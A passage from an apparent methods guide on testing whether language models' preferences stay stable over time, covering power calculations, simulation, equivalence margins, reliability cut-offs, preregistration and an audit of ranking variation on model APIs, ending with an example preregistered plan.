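$$n = b + \frac{c^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{[z(r_A)-z(r_0)]^2}$$

where $z(r)$ is Fisher's transformation. To show that Spearman's rho exceeds 0.80 when its true value is 0.90, the researcher needs about 66 items for a power of 0.80. For a true value of 0.85, the number rises to about 340.

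The value to enter is again the one expected after sampling noise, not the one that unlimited calls would give. These formulas are approximations that assume few ties, and they can be badly wrong when the list is short or full of near-ties.

### When no formula fits

Preference studies often combine features that no sample-size formula covers, such as Bradley-Terry scores from adaptively chosen pairs, refusals, or rules with several conditions. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, argues that classical power formulas fail for repeated queries because the outputs are neither independent nor normally distributed. It recommends simulating data and analysing them with the same statistical model that the real study will use.

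For a preference study, the steps are:

1. Choose true choice rates for every item on the first occasion, based on a pilot study.
2. Choose true rates for the second occasion in at least three versions: unchanged, changed by exactly as much as the rule allows, and changed by more.
3. Draw simulated calls from those rates, including position effects, refusals and any other complication expected in the real data.
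4. Apply the whole decision rule to the simulated data and record the verdict.
5. Repeat this thousands of times for each version, then vary the numbers of items and calls.

The share of "stable" verdicts is the power in the unchanged version and the rate of false stable verdicts in the other two. With 10,000 simulated studies, the standard error of an estimated power of 0.80 is 0.4 percentage points. A simulation may also show that a design won't work with any feasible amount of sampling.

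In the first step, the rates observed in a pilot vary more than the true rates because they include sampling noise. If the true variance is 0.04 and the pilot has 20 calls per item, the observed variance will be about 0.05. A researcher who simulates from the observed rates will then expect a correlation of about 0.84 with 20 calls, when the correct figure is 0.79. To avoid this error, the researcher can subtract the estimated noise from the observed variance and pull the rates towards their average until their variance matches the result.

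Existing data can also replace assumed rates. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used data from an earlier study with 60 simulated participants per model. The researchers repeatedly drew between 5 and 60 of the participants, or between 18 and 78 of each participant's choices, and calculated how the standard error of their estimates changed with the number drawn. This measures precision directly, unlike a search for the smallest sample with no significant differences. But the earlier study worded its prompts differently, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the new wording produced the same amount of noise.

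*Code-Anchored Review Feedback* points out that once the results are in, power computed from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value. It instead reports the smallest effect its design could have detected. For one model on one group of tasks, that was 34.7 percentage points of correctness, so the study treats its results for individual groups as descriptive. In a stability study, the confidence interval for the change serves the same purpose.

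## Where the threshold should come from

Sample-size calculations require a threshold or margin chosen in advance, and that choice can determine whether a preference is declared stable. A researcher can follow convention, base the choice on the decision that depends on the preference, or pick a value that keeps the rule's error rates acceptable.

### Conventional cut-offs

Conventional cut-offs make studies easier to compare and leave researchers less room to pick a threshold that suits their results. The 0.80 that Jee and Shaw required for their film rankings is one example.

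Researchers most often attribute such figures to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1978), usually citing it for the claim that a reliability of 0.70 is acceptable. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked this claim against the book in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. Nunnally accepted 0.70 only for early-stage research, where it saves time and effort, and considered 0.80 adequate for basic research. For important decisions that depend on one person's exact score, he set a minimum of 0.90 and preferred 0.95.

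Lance and colleagues then searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited Nunnally's book for the 0.70 cut-off. Only four of them concerned early research or developing a new scale. Another 26 applied 0.70 to basic or applied research, for which Nunnally had recommended a higher value, and eight used scales that fell below 0.70 anyway. Twelve articles credited a different cut-off, 0.70 for an index of agreement within groups, to a 1984 paper that never mentions it. Lance and colleagues traced that cut-off to a telephone call and a little-known book chapter.

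Nunnally set higher standards because considerable error remains even when reliability looks good. The table shows how much remains for choice rates whose true values have a variance of 0.04 across tasks.

| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Smallest change in one task that stands out from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13 points | 36 points |
| 0.80 | 10 points | 28 points |
| 0.90 | 7 points | 18 points |
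| 0.95 | 5 points | 13 points |

A reliability of 0.80 may be enough for a study of general patterns across tasks, but it is too low for a welfare researcher deciding whether a model still tends to skip one particular task.

Researchers can choose between different sets of labels for the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses the labels of Koo and Li (2016), while *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures, uses those of Cicchetti.

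| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.40 | poor | poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | poor | fair |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | moderate | fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | moderate | good |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | good | excellent |
| above 0.90 | excellent | excellent |

Authors sometimes confuse Cicchetti's bands with Koo and Li's. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* prints Cicchetti's bands but attributes them to Koo and Li. It calls an ICC of 0.751 "good", which is correct on Koo and Li's scale but not on Cicchetti's. A paper can also apply more than one standard. *Reliability of the test of gross motor development* requires an ICC above 0.70 for adequate reliability in general, but only 0.60 for individual skills.

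Convention therefore leaves more room for choice than its supporters suggest, including the choice of which coefficient to compare with the cut-off. In the earlier example in which every choice rate halved, the consistency ICC was 0.80 and the agreement ICC was 0.40, so under Koo and Li's labels the same data would be "good" by the first coefficient and "poor" by the second. Koo and Li ask authors to report which form they used, whether it describes a single measurement or an average, and the confidence interval, all of which are more useful to a reader than the label.

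### From a decision to a margin

The alternative is to ask what change would matter to someone. Suppose a developer excuses a model from any task that it accepts in fewer than half of calls. When the developer first measures the model's acceptance rate for the sorting task, it is 0.35, so the developer excuses the model from it. Some months later, the developer measures the rate again to decide whether to continue the exemption.

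The exemption would be wrong if the rate had risen to 0.50, an increase of 15 points. No fall would change the decision, so the margin applies only to increases, and the developer needs only one of the two one-sided tests. If the rate has not changed, about 125 calls on each occasion give that test a power of 0.80.

Under the same policy, the margin varies by task. When a task's rate is 0.45, the margin is five points and the test needs about 1,220 calls per occasion. At 0.49, the margin is one point and the test needs about 31,000. Few people would care whether the true rate was 0.49 or 0.50, so the developer would do better to define a band around 0.50 in which either decision is acceptable.

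Sampling error in the first measurement also affects the margin. With 125 calls, the 95 per cent interval for a rate of 0.35 runs from 0.27 to 0.43, so the true rate could be only about seven points below 0.50. A developer who cares only about the exemption can avoid this problem by testing the new rate directly against 0.50.

A margin for the change itself is more useful when a researcher wants to know whether an earlier finding still holds. Suppose a paper reported that a model accepts sorting tasks 20 percentage points more often than summarising tasks. If each rate has since moved by less than ten points, sorting must still be ahead. Readers can therefore check the ten-point margin against the paper's conclusion, although they may disagree about whether that conclusion is the one that matters.

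### When no decision supplies the margin

Many studies have no such decision to work from, and their results can depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compared five designs for the router in a language model, the part that sends each token to a few of the model's many small networks. The comparison used cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but only five were with a margin of 0.02.

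They justify 0.03 by comparing it with two differences in their own data. Two training runs of the same design with different random seeds differed by 0.013. A control router of another type had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the five designs. Choosing a margin wider than the noise and narrower than a known difference makes sense, but 0.02 also meets both conditions and gives a different answer.

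For the two designs that differed most, the 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.017 to 0.030, so it just reached the 0.03 margin. For the control it ran from 0.025 to 0.041, so the control failed the equivalence test at 0.03, but the data do not show that its difference exceeded 0.03. The control would also have passed at 0.05, the widest margin that Ternovtsii and Bilak report, so a margin that wide could not have separated it from the other designs.

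Researchers who study preferences could find similar reference points by measuring how much a choice rate varies between two halves of one occasion, and how much it moves when they change the model's instructions. These figures would show what the instrument can detect, but not how large a change has to be before it matters.

Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021) had even less to guide their choice of margin. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* tested whether automatic scores for summaries correlate with human ratings equally well after translation. Before correction for multiple tests, 56 per cent of the comparisons were equivalent with a flat margin of 0.05, 17 per cent with a margin equal to the standard deviation of the correlations for individual experts, and 42 per cent with a margin equal to the largest difference between experts. Braun and colleagues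 say they had no strong basis for choosing a margin, and they show how the results change as it widens. Without such a basis, reporting results for the whole range of margins is better than defending one.

### Human consistency as a benchmark

Another option is to require a model to be as consistent as people are. This has some appeal, because we credit people with preferences even though they don't give the same answer every time.

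*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for such a benchmark. The researchers asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were repeated throughout. In the larger of the two studies, each of these pairs appeared twice per session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details varied. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice.

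Average stability was about 99 per cent for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88 per cent for controversial ones. Of the 52 people in the analysis, 47 changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once. Boerstler and colleagues also cite research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their answer.

People's choices were less stable when they seemed to give the two patients similar priority, so the human benchmark depends on the questions. A fair comparison would put the same questions to people and models the same number of times. The people in the benchmark may also have been unusually diligent, because the analysis left out the 30 of 82 recruits who gave fewer than half of the requested answers.

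A larger problem is that this measure, like Bronder's eight-out-of-ten rule, depends on how strong a preference is. A model with a constant choice rate of 0.55 would score about 60 per cent on average over 20 calls, far below the human figure for controversial pairs. A better human benchmark for change over time is how far people's choice rates move between occasions.

In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues avoided the related mistake of assuming that a perfectly consistent chooser would score 100 per cent. They trained a statistical model on each session's choices and checked how often models from different sessions of the same person made the same prediction. On average, the models agreed about 80 per cent of the time. When they simulated choices from a fixed rule, agreement was still only about 89 per cent, because each model learned from a limited set of choices. Only about nine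 points therefore separated people from a perfectly consistent chooser, and the rest of the shortfall from 100 per cent could have come from the method.

### Choosing a threshold by its error rates

Researchers can apply the same kind of check to a decision rule before a study begins. A rule's operating characteristic is the probability that it returns "stable", plotted against how stable the preference really is. This curve shows how a threshold behaves in a particular design, which can't be determined from the threshold's value alone.

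One example is the rule from the sample-size calculations, which requires a correlation above 0.80 between two occasions. There are again 30 tasks, whose true choice rates have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. The next table gives the approximate probability of a "stable" verdict, calculated with Fisher's transformation. The second column converts each true correlation into the root-mean-square change in the tasks' true rates, assuming that their mean and variance stay the same.

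| True correlation | Typical change per task | 20 calls per task | 50 calls per task | 200 calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 45% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 6 points | 27% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.90 | 9 points | 14% | 59% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 13 points | 3% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.70 | 15 points | 1% | 3% | 8% |

As before, an unchanged preference often fails with 20 calls per task but rarely with 50. The lower rows show the opposite risk, that a changed preference passes. With 50 calls, a preference with a true correlation of 0.70 passes only about 3 per cent of the time. Using 200 calls makes every preference more likely to pass, including changed ones. If a typical change of 13 points counts as instability, a 39 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the preference stable is far too high.

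The researcher can instead derive the threshold from the error rates. Suppose a preference with a true correlation of 0.80 should pass no more than about 5 per cent of the time. With 30 tasks and 50 calls per task, this requires a threshold of about 0.84, and an unchanged preference then passes about 92 per cent of the time. With 100 tasks and 20 calls per task, the required threshold is about 0.72, and an unchanged preference passes about 95 per cent of the time. Two studies that accept the same error rate may therefore need quite different thresholds, and a shared cut-off of 0.80 would make them less comparable.

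These results depend on the assumed variance of the true rates across tasks. If the variance were 0.01 instead of 0.04, an unchanged preference would pass the 0.80 threshold less than 10 per cent of the time, even with 50 calls per task. A researcher who is unsure of the variance should calculate the curve for several plausible values and check the chosen design by simulation.

An operating characteristic also cannot show how much change is too much, which depends on how the preference will be used, as in the case of the exemption. The strongest justification for a threshold starts from the largest change acceptable for that use, then relies on the operating characteristic to find a threshold that detects larger changes often enough.

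### Thresholds taken from the study's own data

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, chose thresholds partly by looking at their results. They studied 27,803 records of AI agents carrying out tasks over many steps, covering 80 language models. From these records they computed 318 features, such as how often an agent moves from one planning step to another or uses words like "please", to find those that reflect the model rather than the task.

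Each feature had to pass three tests. The first randomly split the records for each model and task into two halves, averaged the feature within each half, and required a corrected correlation of at least 0.70 between the two sets of averages. This left 179 features. The second required differences between models to recur across tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.30, and left 118. The third required differences between models to account for at least a tenth of the variance between individual records (an ICC of at least 0.10), and left 79.

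Zhao and colleagues say they based their thresholds on psychometric convention and the distribution of their data. They cite Nunnally for 0.70 as the recommended minimum, a simplification that Lance and colleagues criticised. But what Nunnally actually wrote supports using 0.70 here, because Zhao's study is an early exploration. The 0.30 threshold comes from research on people, whose behaviour in different situations rarely correlates above that level. It may be easier to reach in this study, which correlates averages over many records, because averaging reduces noise.

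For the ICC, they cite a convention that treats 0.10 as a medium effect, and add that this cut-off separates the useful features from a large group with values near zero. An ICC of 0.10 is low for a single record, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of 30 records has a reliability of 0.77. The exact cut-off still matters, because at least nine of the 31 retained features that describe agents' actions have an ICC of 0.11, and a threshold of 0.12 would have removed them.

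This approach is reasonable for exploration. The tests selected features for a further analysis, which grouped them into six broader traits. Including a few weak features does limited harm at that stage, and a threshold that follows a natural gap in the data is a sensible way to shorten a long list. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with each type of task left out in turn, to see whether the traits depended on any one type.

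A confirmatory verdict must meet a higher standard, because readers will take "stable" to mean that the preference passed a test it could have failed. If the researcher sets the threshold just below a cluster of high values, the features in that cluster are certain to pass. Some features just above the threshold will also have scored that high by luck and would fall below it in new data. The probability of a false stable verdict is then unknown, because the operating characteristic is calculated for a threshold that does not depend on the results. A researcher who wants to use the distribution of scores can set the threshold from a pilot study and reach the verdict on data collected afterwards.

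## What fixing the rule before data collection achieves

Fixing the rule before data collection prevents a researcher from choosing an analysis after seeing which verdict it gives. Collecting new data for the verdict doesn't prevent this on its own. Suppose a researcher has measured choice rates for 30 tasks on two occasions. They could compare the two sets of rates by rank agreement, an intraclass correlation, an equivalence test on the average change or an interval Bayes factor. All four are defensible, so without a fixed rule the researcher could run them all and report whichever result is "stable".

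### How a free choice of rule raises the error rate

Suppose each of the four rules gives a false stable verdict 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

The researcher's risk is then 18.5 per cent if the rules go wrong independently. Rules applied to the same data tend to go wrong together, so the risk will usually be lower, but it always lies between 5 and 20 per cent.

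Besides choosing the statistic, the researcher decides which wordings to include, whether a refusal counts as a skip, which tasks to drop and when to stop making calls. If each of these five decisions has two options, there are 32 possible analyses of the same preference.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of such freedom by simulating experiments with no true difference between groups. A researcher who could choose between two correlated outcome measures and their average would find a significant difference 9.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. Adding the freedom to collect more data, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions raised this to 60.7 per cent. The mechanism that produces these false claims of a difference also produces false claims of stability.

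Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students, who heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. When they adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.04). They reached the impossible result that a song made people younger with legitimate statistics and truthful but incomplete reporting. They think most researchers who exploit freedom in collecting and analyzing data do so without bad intent.

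Their remedy was mainly disclosure. Authors should list every variable and condition, report the results without any exclusions, and decide before they start when to stop collecting data. Preregistration goes further by recording the whole analysis in advance. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) base the case for it on the difference between prediction and postdiction (explaining data one has already seen).

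*Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, a later paper by Nosek, Beck and colleagues, lists three aims of preregistration: showing which analyses the researchers planned, helping readers detect selective reporting, and leaving a public record of studies that are never published. The last aim matters for stability because if researchers publish only their "stable" verdicts, the literature will make models look steadier than they are.

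### What a fixed rule cannot do

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject both the strong claim that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the build-up of errors over many tests, and the weak claim that it prompts researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a test is only as informative as the match between its statistical model and the theory behind it, and that recording a plan does little to improve a poor match. Lakens (2025) quotes their view that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary".

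This criticism is partly right about preference studies. A researcher who preregisters a threshold of 0.90 for Spearman's rho on four options is requiring an exact match, perhaps without noticing, and preregistering the threshold does not make it more sensible. But no theory of model preferences yet determines whether to use rho, an intraclass correlation or an equivalence test. Until one does, researchers can choose among several defensible rules, and choosing after seeing the results will raise the error rate.

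Supporters and critics of preregistration agree on some points. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a point-by-point reply, begins by agreeing that work without preregistration can be excellent and that preregistered work can be worthless. Morey, in *You must tug that thread*, also warns against treating preregistered analyses as a gold standard. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes it harder to search for a significant result, but points out that it leaves scientists' incentives unchanged.

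The evidence from psychology is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to earlier research, it did not find fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors in the preregistered group. Researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preregistration. Vague plans could also weaken the effect, because preregistration works by limiting researchers' freedom (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, 2020). For example, a plan "to test whether the preference is stable" would still allow all 32 analyses.

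Researchers who study language processing have also debated preregistration. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it in *Preregistering NLP research* and favoured registered reports. Reviewers of a registered report judge the plan before any results exist, so a negative result has the same chance of publication as a positive one.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) responded with *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic objects that a researcher can explore the data first and then preregister only the hypothesis that worked. The supporter suggests preregistering before collecting data, but the sceptic replies that few NLP studies collect any. This objection is weaker for preference studies, which generate new data each time. But model calls are so quick and cheap that a researcher could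 finish a study before registering it, so the dates of the calls should also be public.

The sceptic also fears that researchers will become more attached to a prediction once they make it public, and that students will choose safe, confirmatory projects. The supporter replies that exploratory work can continue without preregistration as long as researchers label it as such. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the field should require preregistration only where false positives could do serious harm, because precautions against false positives also make researchers miss some true discoveries. They add that mistakes are less dangerous in a field where others can quickly rerun the work.

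By this standard, a first scan of 50 possible preferences does not need preregistration, but a welfare assessment that will guide a developer's policy does. The argument about quick correction is also weaker for stability over time, because nobody can repeat the first round of measurements once the provider has withdrawn the model.

### An audit that failed its own thresholds

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show what a fixed rule can and can't prevent. They wanted to know whether a model can tell from a partial solution if the final answer will be right. Their audit tested models that rank solutions to arithmetic problems, not models that state preferences, but in both cases the question is whether a ranking recurs. Neither of their two campaigns got past checking the instrument. They made 52,988 request attempts, but the two main verdicts rest on 31 groups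 of solutions and 100 repeated requests.

In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 problems. A second model saw a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution's steps and answered A or B to mean right or wrong. The researchers turned the label probabilities into a score. In an early version, swapping the meanings of A and B tended to reverse the ranking of the four solutions, with a median rho of −0.632. The researchers then asked every question with both meanings and averaged the results.

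The revised instrument passed the stability test for scores but failed the one for rankings. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements in the same session, the scores moved by a median of 0.0067, within the permitted 0.03. But the median rho between the repeated rankings was 0.400, below the required 0.90, and 29 of the 31 groups missed that threshold.

Near-ties explain how steady scores could produce unsteady rankings. In a typical group, the smallest gap between neighbouring solutions' scores was about 0.0000000003, while repeating a measurement moved a score by roughly 20 million times as much. Twelve of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties, and rho was undefined for the 32nd. About 78 per cent of the solutions were correct, and only 16 per cent of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, so for most problems there was little to rank. The threshold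 was also strict, because without ties, a rho of at least 0.90 on four solutions requires the two rankings to match exactly.

More sampling would not have solved the problem. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design that replaced each score with the share of "correct" verdicts in repeated yes-or-no answers. Even with 500 answers per measurement, which would have required 748,000 calls, the design passed in none of 500 simulated studies, and the median rho was only 0.57. These figures are approximate because the simulation treated the observed scores as the true probabilities, but extra answers cannot separate exact ties.

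### The same replays under three measures

In the second campaign, the researchers asked a model to rank ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, they sent 100 of the requests again, byte for byte, and compared the rankings.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Entire ranking | 78 of 100 (0.78) |
| First choice | 95 of 100 (0.95) |
| Order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 (0.986) |

The rule required at least 0.99 for the entire ranking, so the instrument failed. If the researchers had been free to choose a measure after collecting the data, they could have reported agreement of 0.986 and called the rankings almost perfectly stable. Fixing the rule beforehand prevented this, which is the audit's best practical argument for preregistration.

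The figures differ so much because one swap anywhere in a list of ten means the whole ranking no longer matches. Ten solutions make 45 pairs, and if each pair independently kept its order with probability 0.986, the whole ranking would match only about half the time. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed from the original by one swap of adjacent solutions. Someone who needs only the best solution could reasonably ignore most of these changes.

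The threshold of 0.99 allowed at most one changed ranking in 100. Even a model whose true agreement rate was exactly 0.99 would fail such a test about 26 per cent of the time.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that the service had changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests in five sessions on each of two days. Median agreement on the full ranking was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days. The original result of 0.78 was therefore within the variation found in a single day.

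The rule set in advance was that a difference below 0.03 would mean the date had no distinct effect. The observed difference of 0.005 met that condition, but only 87 per cent of the bootstrap samples fell inside the band, so a 90 per cent interval would have extended beyond it and an equivalence test would have returned "undetermined". A second round over five days gave stronger evidence, with medians of 0.815 and 0.810 and an interval inside the band. One of those days was less stable, at 0.78, and nothing recorded would have identified it in advance.

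Four providers' services showed similar variation, with median same-day agreement from 0.74 to 0.88. A likely cause is that providers process many users' requests in one batch, whose size can slightly alter the calculations and so change the next token. When the researchers ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, 1.3 per cent of valid rankings disagreed while the server was quiet, and 10.8 per cent disagreed while it handled eight other streams of requests. A busy server can therefore cause such variation, but this test does not show that it did so at the four providers.

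Information returned with the answers did not help detect the variation. In the original replay, the model name and the other recorded fields stayed the same for all 100 requests, including the 22 whose rankings changed. Some providers also return a "fingerprint", a code for the system configuration. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and rankings with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than rankings with different ones (0.854 against 0.884). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but agreement was still only 0.879.

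Larger changes can also occur under the same model name. An undated name may later point to a different model. A dated name normally fixes the weights, but Zhu and Zhang note, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the surrounding infrastructure can still change and slightly alter the model's behaviour. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, giving rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 under an unchanged name, which is far more than a slight change.

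A researcher who compares two dates needs repeats within each date, because otherwise ordinary variation can look like an update to the model. Even with repeats, a change in choice rates shows only that the service behaves differently, and may not reveal whether the provider changed the weights or the surrounding software.

### Pilot, simulate, then freeze

Zhu and Zhang's audit had two failed thresholds because they fixed both before measuring how much the scores varied or how far apart the solutions were. They recommend running a pilot, simulating how the rule would perform, and freezing the rule only if it works. They suggest that a sound instrument should pass at least 90 per cent of the time and a degraded one at most 10 per cent. A pilot of about a thousand calls, 2 per cent of the number they made, would have shown that both thresholds were unreachable.

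A pilot answers part of the criticism from Szollosi and colleagues. Preregistration does not make a bad rule good, but a pilot can reveal that the rule is bad while there is still time to change it. However, the pilot has to test the right thing. Hung fixed a screening rule in advance that admitted any model that engaged with at least half of 50 test questions. All eight models passed, but three later gave too many unusable answers to stay in the main analysis. A pilot with the study's actual instruments and scoring method would have been a better guide.

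Zhu and Zhang also recommend combining several calls into one measurement. For rankings, a researcher can add up each option's positions across the calls and rank the totals, which is called a Borda count. In their simulation, two single rankings were identical about 80 per cent of the time. Two combined rankings were identical 94 per cent of the time with three calls each, 98 per cent with five and 99.9 per cent with nine. The figures are based on the variation on one service, so other studies would need their own pilot.

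The researcher has to fix the number of calls before collecting data and keep every result. Repeating a request until two rankings agree, or discarding rankings that differ, would make any instrument look stable. Combining rankings from several calls also changes the claim, because the combined ranking can be stable even if a single call would not reproduce it.

The audit's detailed analysis of near-ties covers only one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers' choice of problems produced the ties. Preferences between clearly separated options could be much more stable. In a separate test with planted errors, the model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in 76 to 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the size of the error, though the type of error mattered more.

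Zhu and Zhang disclose that they froze part of the second campaign's plan only after seeing two development results, so they do not call the campaign fully preregistered. They fixed the replay test and its 0.99 threshold before the replay began. They also disclose that they could not check the follow-up requests byte for byte against the originals, because their archive stored the originals in a different form. Neither problem affects the comparison of same-day and cross-day results, which uses only the new requests.

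### Correcting for the number of preferences

A plan must also state how many preferences the researcher will test. Suppose 20 preferences have each changed by exactly the margin, and each equivalence test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring the preference stable. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one such error is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. If a paper reported only the preferences that passed, readers would see no sign of this problem. Nosek and colleagues say one benefit of preregistration is that a public plan shows how many tests the researchers intended to run.

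The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 preferences, each one-sided test uses a threshold of 0.25 per cent instead of 5, which keeps the chance of wrongly declaring any of them stable at or below 5 per cent. With a true rate of 0.70 and a ten-point margin, the stricter threshold raises the number of calls needed for a power of 0.80 from 360 to about 700 per occasion for each preference.

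Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A third option, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of errors among the preferences declared stable. It suits an exploratory scan in which a few errors do little harm.

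A rule that requires every preference to pass still needs no correction, but one is necessary if users will act on each verdict separately.

### An example rule

Suppose a developer lets a model skip ten kinds of task and wants to know whether the model's willingness to do each one is the same after eight weeks. Before the first measurement, a researcher files the following plan with a public registry.

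| Part of the rule | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version from one provider. The researcher logs the model name returned with every reply. If the provider withdraws the version before the second occasion, there is no verdict. |
| Items | Ten named tasks, each offered against the fixed alternative of skipping it. |
| Prompts | Two wordings, each with both option orders. Every call opens a fresh conversation. The verdicts apply only to these prompts. |
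| Settings | Temperature 1, no system prompt, reasoning switched off, and the same length limit on both occasions. |
| Calls | 800 per task on each occasion, made up of 40 calls for each of the four prompts on each of five days. No early stopping and no extra calls. |
| Statistic | The change in the task's acceptance rate, with a 99 per cent confidence interval. |
| Margin | Ten points in either direction, because the developer will review its policy on a task only if the rate has moved that far. |
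| Refusals | A reply that neither does nor skips the task counts as not accepting it. If such replies exceed 2 per cent on either occasion, the task cannot be declared stable. The researcher resends a request only if no reply arrives. |
| Variation between days | If the five daily rates within an occasion differ by more than chance allows (p < 0.001), the task cannot be declared stable. |
| Verdicts | Stable if the whole interval lies inside the margin, unstable if it lies wholly beyond the margin on one side, and undetermined otherwise. |
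| Number of preferences | Ten, with Bonferroni's correction. Each one-sided test runs at 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to the 99 per cent interval. |
| Deviations | A dated list of every departure from the plan, with the reason and, where possible, the result under the original plan. |

The plan should include the code that extracts answers from the replies. Singh found that changing only the extraction method raised one model's score on a set of maths problems from 0.232 to 0.566 for the same outputs.

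Before writing the plan, the researcher runs a pilot of 50 calls per task to find unclear prompts, estimate how often the model refuses, and simulate the rule. The researcher then leaves the pilot calls out of the data for both occasions.

If refusals are rare and the daily rates are steady, the rule returns "stable" about 85 per cent of the time for a task whose true rate stays at 0.50, and about 93 per cent of the time for one that stays at 0.70. Nosek and colleagues describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", so the researcher can still correct a mistake in the plan. Where possible, the researcher should record the correction before anyone sees the results it affects.

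Suppose the model accepts the sorting task in 440 of 800 calls on the first occasion and 408 on the second, so its rate falls from 0.55 to 0.51. The 99 per cent interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 10.4, and the verdict is "undetermined". If the researcher had planned to test only this task, the verdict would have been "stable", because the 90 per cent interval would have applied, and it runs from almost zero to a fall of about 8 points. Under Holm's method, the verdict would also have been "stable" if at least four of the other nine tasks had passed with smaller p-values. The researcher therefore has to name the correction method in the plan.
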